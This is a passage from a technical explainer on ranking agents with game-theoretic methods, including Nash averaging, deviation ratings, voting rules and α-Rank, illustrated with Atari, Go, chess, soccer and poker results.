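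The proof shows that any equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium after the clone is added, however A's weight is divided between the two copies. If the original game has only one equilibrium, adding the clone therefore doesn't change the scores. If it has several, the scores can change under the maximum-entropy rule. Suppose E and F always draw with each other, while G loses to E with log-odds of 1 and to F with log-odds of 2. Any mixture of E and F is an equilibrium. The rule gives E and F half the weight each, so G's score is −1.5. If a clone of E is added, the rule gives a third to each of E, its clone and F, and G's score rises to −1.33. Measured win rates rarely produce exact draws, so this exception matters little in practice for two-player zero-sum games, but it matters much more in other games, which often have many equilibria.

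Continuity here means that small errors in the data do little harm to someone who plays the mixture. If every log-odds entry is accurate to within 0.1, no opponent can gain more than 0.1 on average against the computed mixture. But this says nothing about the scores, which can change abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with three agents, here called X, Y and Z. X beats Y and Y beats Z, both with log-odds of 1 + ε, and Z beats X with log-odds of 1 − 2ε. As ε grows, the cycle weakens, and it breaks when ε passes ½:

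| ε | Chance that Z beats X | Weights of X, Y, Z | Scores of X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.25 | 62.2% | 0.42, 0.17, 0.42 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.49 | 50.5% | 0.497, 0.007, 0.497 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51 | 49.5% | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |
| 0.75 | 37.8% | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1.75, −0.50 |

When ε rises from 0.49 to 0.51, Z's chance of beating X falls by one percentage point, and Y drops from joint first to a clear last, although it still beats Z 82 per cent of the time. Even after 10,000 games between X and Z, the standard error of the win rate would be half a percentage point, so a researcher could easily be unsure which of the two rankings is correct. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a smoothed equilibrium that is more stable, but it is not clone-invariant.

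The equilibrium is easy to interpret in two extreme cases. It gives every agent the same weight if and only if each agent's log-odds of winning sum to zero over its opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors. If Elo's model holds exactly, all the weight goes to the highest-rated agent, and each other agent's score shows how far behind it is. Both results are sensible, but most real tables fall between these cases, where no simple formula describes the equilibrium.

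Nash averaging also partly corrects one of Elo's errors on transitive games. In the earlier three-player example, player 1 beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, but Elo ranks player 2 above player 1. Nash averaging ranks player 1 first, but it scores players 2 and 3 only on their games against player 1. Both therefore get −0.41, even though player 2 beats player 3 nine times in ten.

### Ties and missing agents

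All agents with positive weight score 0, so they tie. Marris and colleagues consider this a strength because, in their view, a ranking should not separate agents that form a cycle. They applied the method to the 2018–19 season of the Premier League, England's top football division. Most of the equilibrium weight went to a weak cycle that included Manchester City, Chelsea, Leicester and Crystal Palace, so two mid-table clubs tied with Manchester City. Each pair of clubs meets only twice a season, so one upset can create such a cycle.

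Ties can also hide how exploitable an agent is. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock scores the same as one that picks each sign with equal probability, because both break even against the equilibrium. An opponent who knows their strategies can beat the first agent every time but can only break even on average against the second.

Clone invariance protects against extra copies, but not against the loss of an agent that has no copy. The scores of the four agents change a great deal when one of them is missing:

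| Agents present | First place (score 0) | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| All four | A, B, C | D −0.73 |
| Without A | B | C and D −2.20 |
| Without B | C | A and D −2.20 |
| Without C | A, B, D | None |
| Without D | A, B, C | None |

Removing C moves D from last place to joint first, although D plays no differently. Removing A instead drops C into a tie with D, even though C beats D nine times in ten. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its data and recommend it for diverse sets of agents, but even a set of thousands can lack an agent that would change the ranking.

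### Tasks as opponents

Nash averaging can also rank agents that never meet but attempt the same tasks. One player chooses an agent and tries to get a high score, while the other chooses a task and tries to keep the score low. Balduzzi and colleagues use an example with three agents, unrelated to the four above, to show why a plain average is unreliable:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 |
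|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 |
| **B** | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 |
| **C** | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 |

On the first three tasks, the averages are 86 for A, 85 for B and 84 for C. Adding the near-copy reverses the order, and C leads with 87.5. The equilibrium is the same with or without the near-copy. It puts 70 per cent of the weight on task 1 and 30 per cent on task 3, which gives A and C 85.06 each and B 85. Neither the near-copy nor task 2 affects these scores.

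In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues used this method to re-evaluate published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The agents included several learning programs, a human player and a program that moved at random. The human player tied for first with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had not surpassed humans on Atari as a whole, and that averages suggested otherwise because the benchmark contained too many games that suited the programs.

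In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) found that the same approach discarded most of the data. With eight programs and 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight, and four programs tied for first. When they added a human player and a random program, the human replaced one of the four, and only one of the original four games kept any weight. The largest weight went to Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration and was notoriously hard for programs of that period. The human's first place therefore shows that on some games no program could replace a human, but not that humans are better at Atari overall.

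The user also has no way to make one task count for more. In an ordinary average, the user could enter an important task twice, but with a clone-invariant method the copy has no effect. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this as a drawback, since a user may have good reasons to disagree with the equilibrium's weights.

### Why other games are harder

All the results so far depend on having two players with opposite interests. In such games, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly, and it doesn't matter which equilibrium each player uses, because any combination gives the same payoff. Both advantages disappear when there are more players or when the payoffs don't sum to zero. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of driving. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right,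 but the payoffs don't determine which one should be used to rate the drivers.

The choice can reverse a ranking. In Bach or Stravinsky, a standard example that Marris and colleagues use, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both go to Bach, the Bach fan gets 3 and the Stravinsky fan gets 2. If both go to Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. The game has three Nash equilibria, which give the Bach fan's two options different scores:

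| Equilibrium | Bach fan's payoff from Bach | Bach fan's payoff from Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to Bach | 3 | 0 |
| Both go to Stravinsky | 0 | 2 |
| Each goes to their favourite 60% of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Finding even one equilibrium can be very hard in a large game. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that the problem is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find. They also proved that close approximations are just as hard to find. According to Goldberg (2011) in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, the class also includes finding market equilibria and dividing a cake so that nobody envies anyone else. The term "NP-complete" does not apply because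 it describes yes-or-no questions, and *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

Choosing the equilibrium with maximum entropy is also unreliable, because adding copies of a strategy can change the result. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a player has two strategies, and the maximum-entropy mixture gives each half the weight. Adding nine copies of the second strategy raises the combined weight of that strategy and its copies to ten elevenths. Liu and colleagues instead select an equilibrium using "affinity entropy", which treats a set of copies as one strategy.

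### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* avoids the need to choose a single equilibrium. The method uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players can coordinate. Imagine a mediator who draws a strategy profile at random from a known distribution and tells each player their part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by refusing in advance and committing to a fixed strategy while everyone else follows the mediator. For player i and strategy s, the gain from refusing is

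gainᵢ(s) = Σₐ σ(a) [Gᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ) − Gᵢ(a)],

where σ(a) is the probability of profile a, Gᵢ is player i's payoff, and a₋ᵢ is what the other players do in that profile. At equilibrium, no gain is positive. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent. Dropping the requirement of independence makes the problem much easier, because each gain is then a simple weighted sum of the probabilities and linear programming can handle it.

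The rating of a strategy is its gain under a particular kind of equilibrium, which the method finds as follows:

1. Choose the distribution so that the largest gain, over all players and strategies, is as small as possible.
2. Some strategies' gains cannot go below this value without raising another. Fix the value as their rating.
3. Keeping those ratings fixed, make the largest of the remaining gains as small as possible. Repeat until every strategy has a rating.

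In Bach or Stravinsky, the first step leads to a fair coin toss that sends both people to the same concert. Each gets 2.5 on average. If the Bach fan ignores the coin and always goes to Bach, the Stravinsky fan is there only half the time, so the Bach fan averages 1.5, a gain of −1. Always going to Stravinsky would give them an average of 1, a gain of −1.5. The Bach fan's ratings are therefore −1 for Bach and −1.5 for Stravinsky, and the Stravinsky fan's are the reverse. Any bias in the coin, or any chance of sending the two to different concerts, would raise the largest gain above −1.

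The deviation ratings are unique even when many distributions produce them, because each step has only one smallest possible value, and that value is the rating. They are also clone-invariant, meaning that adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change them. The copy has the same gain as the original under every distribution, so it adds no new condition, and dividing probability between the two doesn't change any gain. For example, suppose the Bach fan finds a second entrance to the Stravinsky concert and we count it as a separate option. If we score the Stravinsky fan's options by a plain average over the Bach fan's options, Stravinsky rises from 1.5 to 2 and Bach falls from 1 to 0.67, but the deviation ratings stay the same.

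In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's marginal strategy in a coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium strategy. A strategy's gain is then its payoff against the opponent's equilibrium mixture, minus the value of the game. If the equilibrium is unique, this gain equals the strategy's Nash average up to a constant. For the four agents the constant is 0, so the ratings are again 0 for A, B and C and −0.73 for D. Deviation ratings and Nash averaging can differ when there are several equilibria. In the example where E and F draw and both beat G, G's deviation rating is −2 with or without a clone of E, because the third step makes G's gain as small as possible.

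A small three-player game shows what the more general method adds. Suppose a strong agent scores 1 on an ordinary task and a weak agent scores 0, while both score 0 on an impossible task. If one player chooses an agent and an opponent chooses the task, the opponent always picks the impossible task, and the two agents tie. *Deviation Ratings* instead proposes a game with two players who each choose an agent and a third who chooses the task. Each agent player receives their agent's score minus the other agent's, and the task player receives the size of the difference. The method then proceeds in two rounds:

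- The smallest possible value for the largest gain is 0. To reach it, both agent players must pick the strong agent whenever the ordinary task comes up. The strong agent and both tasks get a rating of 0.
- Only the weak agent remains. Committing to it costs 1 whenever the ordinary task comes up, so its gain is smallest when that task is certain. Its rating is −1.

The three-player game thus separates the agents on a task that one of them can solve. *Deviation Ratings* applied this game to 20 Atari agents, including some newer than those in the 2018 study. Three of the newer learning programs, Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2, tied for first. The human ranked seventh, up from 18th by average score. The human no longer ties with the best programs but still does well on games that are hard for many of them.

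The method has the other limits of equilibrium ratings. It produces ties, and it gives an exploitable strategy the same rating as an unexploitable mixture if both belong to the same cycle. It also needs a payoff for every profile, and a four-player game with 20 agents has 160,000 profiles.

### Ranking by voting

In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues proposed treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. Scores from different tasks then don't need to be on the same scale. By contrast, Nash averaging on raw Atari scores would use only the skiing game, because every agent scores below −10,000 in it. Users can also make a task count more by giving it more votes.

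In the example of three tasks above, A beats both B and C by two votes to one. The near-copy of task 3 adds another vote ranking C first, B second and A third, so every pairing ends in a two-two tie. Copying a task can therefore still change the result under voting. But some voting rules are unaffected by copied agents, including maximal lotteries and two others that Lanctot and colleagues tested.

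Voting can also create cycles among agents that have never played each other. If three tasks rank the agents A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which describes benchmarking as a voting problem, calls the pairwise majority rule the most reasonable of its kind despite this well-known weakness.

Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which handle such cycles with an equilibrium. The payoff for choosing agent i against agent j is the number of voters who prefer i minus the number who prefer j, and the winners are the agents in the equilibrium mixture. Removing the winners and repeating the process gives a full ranking, much as in Nash clustering. If each game between the four agents counts as a vote, A, B and C again share first place and D comes next, so voting doesn't eliminate ties. Its main advantage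 over Nash averaging on tasks is that every task counts, whereas the adversary in Nash averaging may ignore nearly all of them.

Rankings ignore the size of a difference, so an agent that wins a task by one point gets the same vote as one that wins by a thousand. But the results may be more stable. On the Atari data, all nine voting rules ranked the program Rainbow first, and adding the human and the random program barely changed the order of the eight programs.

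Voting can also rank players in games far too large for computing an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, played by 52,958 people. A full payoff table would have about 10³³ profiles. Instead, they treated each game as one vote that ranked its seven players. The Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a player beats head to head, predicted the finishing order in held-out games significantly better than Elo. The Borda count, another voting rule, did significantly worse than Elo.

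Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared the methods directly in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method received two agents' scores on one task and updated its ranking of eight agents. The table gives the average share of agent pairs that each method ranked in the wrong order. Soft Condorcet Optimization is a voting method that adjusts each agent's rating to reduce disagreements with the votes.

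| Method | Artificial data | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 10.6% |

(The Atari figure for Nash averaging is for a version that updates after each result, while the other methods were refitted to all the data so far.)

These results count against Nash averaging as a way to find a consensus order, but the experiments didn't test how it handles cycles or clones. In the artificial data, each task's ranking was a noisy copy of one true order, so there was no reason to concentrate on the hardest tasks. Atari has no known true order, so Lanctot and colleagues used as the reference the ranking that disagreed least with those of the 57 individual games. That ranking itself comes from a voting rule, which gives the voting methods an advantage.

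## How does α-Rank rank agents that form cycles?

α-Rank scores agents by how long each would prevail in an imaginary evolving population. Every individual in the population plays as one of the agents and tends to copy whoever is doing better, and now and then an individual tries a different agent. If one agent beats all the others, the whole population ends up playing as that agent. If the agents form a cycle, the population keeps changing from one to the next, and an agent's score is the share of time during which it prevails.

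Omidshafiei and colleagues designed α-Rank in 2019 for games with any number of players, where Nash equilibria are hard to compute and often not unique. The method uses the population only to turn the agents' measured results into scores, so the agents themselves do not evolve.

### How a mutant takes over

In a game such as chess, where both players choose from the same agents, α-Rank needs only one population of m individuals, for example 50. Suppose all of them play as agent σ until one individual, the mutant, switches to agent τ. α-Rank assumes that mutations are so rare that the whole population settles on either σ or τ before the next one occurs.

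Let Δ be τ's payoff against σ minus σ's payoff against τ. If the payoff is the probability of winning and τ wins 90 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At each step, one randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with another's and may copy it. An individual that plays σ copies one that plays τ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ)),

and copying in the other direction has probability 1 / (1 + e^(αΔ)). The parameter α, called the ranking intensity, controls how much payoffs matter. At α = 0 both probabilities are one half. With α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.8, they are 0.52 and 0.48.

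The number of individuals that play τ therefore rises or falls by one at a time, like a gambler's pile of chips. A fall is e^(−αΔ) times as likely as a rise, whatever the current number. The mutant takes over if the number reaches m before it reaches 0. The chance of this is the fixation probability:

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ) + e^(−2αΔ) + … + e^(−(m−1)αΔ)) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)).

If Δ = 0, every term in the sum is 1, so ρ = 1/m. With m = 50, a neutral mutant takes over with probability 0.02. At α = 0.1, a mutant that wins 90 per cent of the time takes over with probability 0.078, and one that loses 90 per cent of the time does so with probability 0.0016. Even the winning mutant usually dies out, because it starts alone and a little bad luck can eliminate it, but it is about 50 times as likely to take over as the losing one. At α = 1 the winning mutant's chance is 0.55, and at α = 10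 it is above 0.999.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the payoffs and put them in a table.
2. Calculate the fixation probability for every possible mutant in every possible population.
3. Put these numbers in a transition matrix. With n agents, the mutant is equally likely to be any of the n − 1 others, so the population changes from σ to τ with probability ρ/(n − 1) per mutation. Otherwise it stays as it is.
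4. Find the stationary distribution of this matrix, which gives the long-run share of time that the population spends with each agent.
5. Rank the agents by these shares. Repeat with larger values of α until the ranking stops changing.

### The four agents

As α goes to infinity, a mutant that beats the current agent always takes over and one that loses to it never does. In the four-agent example, each agent has three possible mutants. A loses to C and D, so each of them replaces a population of A with probability 1/3 per mutation, and otherwise A stays. Only A can replace B, only B can replace C, and either B or C can replace D.

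In the long run, the population must start playing as each agent as often as it stops. If a, b, c and d are the shares of time, the common factor of 1/3 cancels and this gives

- for A: 2a = b;
- for B: b = c + d;
- for C: c = a + d;
- for D: 2d = a.

The shares must also add up to 1, so b = 0.4, c = 0.3, a = 0.2 and d = 0.1. α-Rank places B first, then C, A and D.

B and C tie under Elo, but under α-Rank it also matters whom they beat. The table shows what happens in an average run of 30 mutations:

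| Agent | Beaten by | Takeovers | Average stay (mutations) | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | A | 4 | 3 | 40% |
| **C** | B | 3 | 3 | 30% |
| **A** | C, D | 4 | 1.5 | 20% |
| **D** | B, C | 2 | 1.5 | 10% |

B and C last equally long once they take over, because each loses to only one agent, but B takes over more often. A population of C always gives way to B, whereas a population of A gives way to C only half the time and to D otherwise. Beating a long-lasting agent therefore raises an agent's rank more than beating a short-lived one. A and D also tie under Elo, but α-Rank places A higher because A is the only agent that beats the long-lasting B, while D beats only the short-lived A.

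This ranking contradicts two of the six results, A's win over B and D's win over A. The order B, C, D, A would contradict only A's win over B, so α-Rank does not minimise the number of contradicted results.

The choice of α makes little difference here once it is large enough:

| α (with m = 50) | B | C | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
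| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Infinite | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

### Response graphs and sink components

At infinite α, only the direction of each takeover matters, so a diagram of arrows called the response graph can replace the payoff table. The graph has a point for every strategy profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another if they differ in a single player's strategy and that player does at least as well after the switch. With one population, the points are the agents, and arrows run from each agent to those that beat or tie with it.

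A sink component is a set of points that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. At infinite α, the process stays in a sink component once it enters. All four agents belong to one sink component, because the arrows form a loop from A to C to B and back to A, and another from A to D to B and back to A. If D lost to A as well, no arrow would lead to D. The sink component would then be A, B and C, the process would spend a third of its time at each, and D would score 0. Omidshafiei and colleagues call such agents transient. An agent that beat all the others would be a sink component by itself and would score 1.

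In the limit, α-Rank therefore reliably identifies the top agent in a transitive game but doesn't rank the others. In the earlier three-player example that Elo ranks incorrectly, player 1 scores 1 and the other two tie at 0. At α = 0.1, the scores are 0.57, 0.36 and 0.07, which puts all three in the correct order.

A Markov–Conley chain is a random walk inside one sink component. At each step, the walk either stays where it is or follows one of the arrows. All strictly profitable switches are equally likely, and switches that leave the payoff unchanged are less likely. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that their evolutionary process becomes such a walk as α goes to infinity, where a switch that leaves the payoff unchanged is 1/m as likely as a profitable one.

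### What does α-Rank have to do with learning?

The justification for α-Rank is that the sink components approximate where learning players end up. The model of learning is replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let xᵢ be the share of a very large population that plays strategy i, fᵢ that strategy's average payoff against the current population, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. The share then changes at the rate

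xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows if it scores above the population average and shrinks if it scores below. The rate of change is the strategy's share times the difference between its score and the average. Suppose half the population plays rock, a quarter plays paper and a quarter plays scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Paper then averages 0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, and the overall average is 0. Paper's share grows at a rate of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, scissors' share shrinks at the same rate, and rock's share is momentarily constant. In a game with several players, each player has a separate population. The same equations describe multiplicative weights, a common learning algorithm, when it takes very small steps.

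Replicator dynamics often never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategies' shares of the population circle the equilibrium forever. Changing the learning rule does not always help. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof that in at least one game, no learning process can lead every starting point to the Nash equilibria. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) shows that such a game must be degenerate in some sense, and describes an artificial process that works in all other games, though it may take exponential time to compute.

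Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore begin with a theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978, which describes the long-run behaviour of any such process. The theorem uses a looser idea of a cycle. Imagine that Alice simulates the process on a computer that makes a small rounding error at every step, and that Bob chooses the errors. A point is chain recurrent if Bob can always bring the simulation back to it, however small the errors and however long the steps. Two such points belong to the same chain component if Bob can get from each to the other. Conley proved that every point either belongs to a chain component or is transient. From a transient point, the process moves towards the chain components, and some quantity falls steadily as it does. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) summarises this as a proof that, under a redefined notion of cycling, every system eventually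 cycles.

In matching pennies, the replicator dynamics have a single chain component, which contains every pair of mixed strategies. In a coordination game, where two players want to make the same choice, they have five: the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium. Only the two profiles in which the players agree are sinks, meaning that arbitrarily small perturbations cannot move play from them to another component.

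Chain components can be infinite in number and are hard to compute. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore consider only sink chain components that are asymptotically stable, which means that the process stays close to the component if it starts close enough, and converges to it. For replicator dynamics in any finite game, they prove that

- there are finitely many asymptotically stable sink chain components;
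- each of them contains at least one Markov–Conley chain;
- each Markov–Conley chain lies inside exactly one chain component.

The proof uses the fact that, after a change of coordinates, replicator dynamics preserve volume wherever every strategy has a positive share. Nearby points therefore can't all converge to a stable set that lies entirely in this region, so a stable set must include points where some strategy has a share of zero. Repeating the argument with the remaining strategies shows that the set contains a pure profile. From that profile, a small nudge lets the process follow any arrow of the response graph, so the stable set also contains everything the arrows can reach, including a whole sink component.

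### How close is the match?

The theorem leaves open whether a stable component exists, and whether there is one for every Markov–Conley chain. Biggar and Shames (2022) partly answered this in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*. They proved that sink chain components always exist under replicator dynamics, whether or not they are asymptotically stable, and that each contains a sink component of the response graph. They conjectured that the two kinds of component match one to one, which they said would greatly strengthen the case for α-Rank.

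*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved a version of this conjecture, which held that every sink component has its own attractor. An attractor is a smallest set of points that draws in everything nearby. Papadimitriou also co-authored the α-Rank paper.

Their three-player counterexample contains a small game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. All three get 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and otherwise they get nothing. Starting from (0, 0, 0), any player gains by switching, but after one switch nobody else wants to move. No series of profitable switches therefore leads to (1, 1, 1). Under replicator dynamics, however, the players can change together. If each chooses 1 with the same probability w, then w changes at the rate

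w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative and is zero only at 0, ½ and 1. A small increase from 0 sends w towards ½, and another sends it on to 1. In the full game, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) belong to different sink components, but any attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) also contains (1, 1, 1). Biggar and Papadimitriou also built a two-player game with two sink components and only one attractor.

These counterexamples do not affect ordinary win-rate tables, which represent two-player zero-sum games. Such a game has only one sink component, and *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that this component corresponds exactly to the only sink chain component. The match is less certain in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, where α-Rank has the clearest advantage over Nash averaging.

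Even an exact match shows only which strategies belong to the component, not how much time the process spends with each. For example, if replicator dynamics start with some of each of the four agents, D dies out. The results among A, B and C cancel, but on average those three gain against D, so the product of their three shares keeps growing as long as D is present. The product cannot exceed 1/27, so D's share must shrink to zero. α-Rank still gives D a tenth of the time because its whole population plays as one agent between mutations. When D appears in a population of A, there is no B or C to keep it out.

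Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a similar two-player game in which one strategy dies out whenever all the strategies are present at the start, even though the only attractor is the whole game. They suggest that a weaker notion of convergence would predict learning better. For the four agents, Nash averaging matches replicator dynamics more closely than α-Rank does, because it gives D no weight.

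### Several players: Battle of the Sexes

With several players, α-Rank uses one population for each player, so that players can have different strategies and payoffs. Each population has settled on one strategy. Together these strategies make up a profile, and α-Rank scores profiles instead of single agents. A mutant appears in one population at a time while the other populations stay the same, and Δ is the mutant's payoff minus the payoff of the others in its population. If player k has nₖ strategies, the number of possible mutants is the sum of nₖ − 1 over all players, and each is equally likely.

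Battle of the Sexes is the same game as Bach or Stravinsky, with an opera and a film instead of the two concerts. Going together is worth 3 to the person whose favourite it is and 2 to the other, and going apart is worth nothing. With α = 0.1 and m = 50, the results are:

| Opera fan | Film fan | Change in payoff for a mutant | Chance that the mutant takes over | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
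| Opera | Opera | −3 or −2 | At most 0.00001 | 50% |
| Film | Film | −2 or −3 | At most 0.00001 | 50% |
| Opera | Film | +2 for either | 0.18 | 0.003% |
| Film | Opera | +3 for either | 0.26 | 0.00002% |

The two coordinated profiles tie for first. The populations spend the least time in the profile where each person attends the other's favourite, because both have more to gain by switching.

### Why does α have to be finite?

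At infinite α, Battle of the Sexes has no unique ranking. Each coordinated profile is a sink component, so populations that reach it never leave. The long-run distribution depends on the starting point and can put all its weight on the opera, all of it on the film, or any mixture of the two. With any finite α, every mutant has some chance of taking over, so the process can get from any profile to any other, which guarantees a single stationary distribution.

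However, leaving a sink component quickly becomes extremely rare as α grows. In Battle of the Sexes with m = 50, the populations leave a coordinated profile about once in 200,000 mutations at α = 0.1. At α = 1, the chance per mutation is around 10⁻⁴³. Ordinary computer arithmetic then rounds the probability of staying to exactly 1, which disconnects the two profiles again. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) describes the usual compromise of using the largest α for which the computer still treats the profiles as connected.

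Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, mention the alternative of taking the infinite limit and adding a small perturbation that reconnects the profiles. The two approaches can disagree. Suppose both people prefer the opera, so each gets 3 there and 2 at the film. The response graph is the same as in Battle of the Sexes. If the perturbation gives every unprofitable switch the same small probability, the opera and the film each get half the time. But with α = 0.1 and m = 50, the opera gets 99.3 per cent, and a larger α brings its share closer to 100. A losing mutant's chance of taking over depends on how much it loses, so payoff sizes still decide between sink components however large α becomes.

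Hakim and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the α-Rank paper, drop the requirement of a single answer and let the outcome depend on where the players start. Each profitable switch has a probability proportional to its gain. If the two opera-lovers start apart, one would gain 3 by joining the other at the opera, and the other would gain 2 by joining the first at the film, so they end up at the opera with probability 0.6. If all four profiles are equally likely starting points, the probability of ending up at the opera is 0.55.

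None of this is necessary for ranking agents by win rate with a single population. In that case, any two agents have at least one arrow between them, so there is only one sink component and the infinite-α limit gives a unique ranking.

### Does it matter by how much an agent wins?

The clearest difference from a Nash equilibrium appears in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, in which the three wins have different sizes. Omidshafiei and colleagues give an example whose equilibrium is to play rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. In a zero-sum game, these weights arise if, for instance, paper beats rock by 0.5, rock beats scissors by 1, and scissors beats paper by only 0.1. With those payoffs and m = 50, the shares of time are:

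| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Infinite | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At α = 0, payoffs have no effect. At intermediate values, paper lasts longest: scissors barely beats it, so most scissors mutants die out. As α grows, a scissors mutant becomes almost certain to take over despite its small advantage. In the limit, the size of the advantage has no effect. Each sign can be replaced only by the mutant that beats it, and that mutant always succeeds, so all three signs last equally long.

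Omidshafiei and colleagues consider this result sensible, because any of the three signs can repeatedly displace another. They call a Nash equilibrium prescriptive, since it specifies what a rational player should do, and α-Rank descriptive, since it identifies the strategies that survive in the long run. A player who used the three equal scores as a mixed strategy would lose about 0.17 a round on average to an opponent who always plays rock, while the equilibrium mixture would break even.

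Ignoring the sizes of payoff differences has advantages. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the Markov–Conley chains, so different players' payoffs don't need a common scale. Biggar and Shames point out that small changes in the payoffs generally don't change the response graph either. *Preference graphs* (2025) makes a broader case for using only the direction of each preference. The path that replicator dynamics take depends heavily on payoff sizes, but the graph strongly influences where they end up, and in some cases determines it completely. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that any sink component consisting of a single cycle is an attractor, whatever the sizes of the gains along it.

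In other games, the sizes do affect the long-run outcome. Biggar and Papadimitriou test whether a sink component in a two-player game is an attractor by comparing the sizes of gains and losses around its edges, so two games with the same arrows can give different results. Hakim and colleagues also use the sizes, weighting each switch by its gain.

The drawback of the large-α limit is that a 51 per cent win rate counts as much as a 99 per cent one. With a smaller α, the margins affect the ranking, but the ranking may then depend on the value the researcher picks. In the biased game, for example, paper has a clear lead at α = 1 but shares first place in the limit.

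## What has α-Rank shown on real agents, and where does it fail?

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested α-Rank in 2019 on programs that play Go, chess, simulated soccer and two small forms of poker. In two of the six meta-games, one agent or profile received the whole score, and in the other four, several shared it. The method is easy to run on payoff tables of this size, but it becomes impractical with many players. Its ranking can also change if a measurement is slightly wrong, if someone adds a copy of an agent, or if α is too small.

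### Six meta-games

The table shows the results for large α. The scores are for agents in the first three games and for profiles in the poker games.

| Game | Agents per player | Agents or profiles scored | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (AlphaGo variants) | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Chess (AlphaZero snapshots) | 56 | 56 | 0.39, 0.22, 0.19 |
| Soccer, two a side | 10 | 10 | 0.42, 0.17, 0.16 |
| Kuhn poker, three players | 4 | 64 | 0.22, 0.14, 0.12 |
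| Kuhn poker, four players | 4 | 256 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 |
| Leduc poker, two players | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |

The AlphaGo variants had different combinations of three parts: quick simulated games (called rollouts), a value network and a policy network. The variant with all three beat the other six. The AlphaGo cycle described earlier included a rival program, Zen, which this test left out. Adding Zen would not change the top score as long as the full variant also beats Zen, because when one agent beats all the others, α-Rank gives the others 0, whether or not they form a cycle. Nash averaging would also put the full variant first, and its scores for the other variants would show how badly each loses to the full one. α-Rank's contribution here is its diagram of takeovers, which shows no cycle among the seven variants, whereas Elo ratings can't show whether there is one.

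The chess agents were snapshots of one AlphaZero network at different stages of training. The last snapshot, taken at 99.4 per cent of training, ranked first with a score of 0.39. The one from 86.4 per cent ranked fifth, ahead of later snapshots from 88.8, 90.3 and 93.3 per cent. At large α, an agent that beats all the others scores 1, so a score of 0.39 means that at least one earlier snapshot beats or ties with the last, which Elo ratings would not show.

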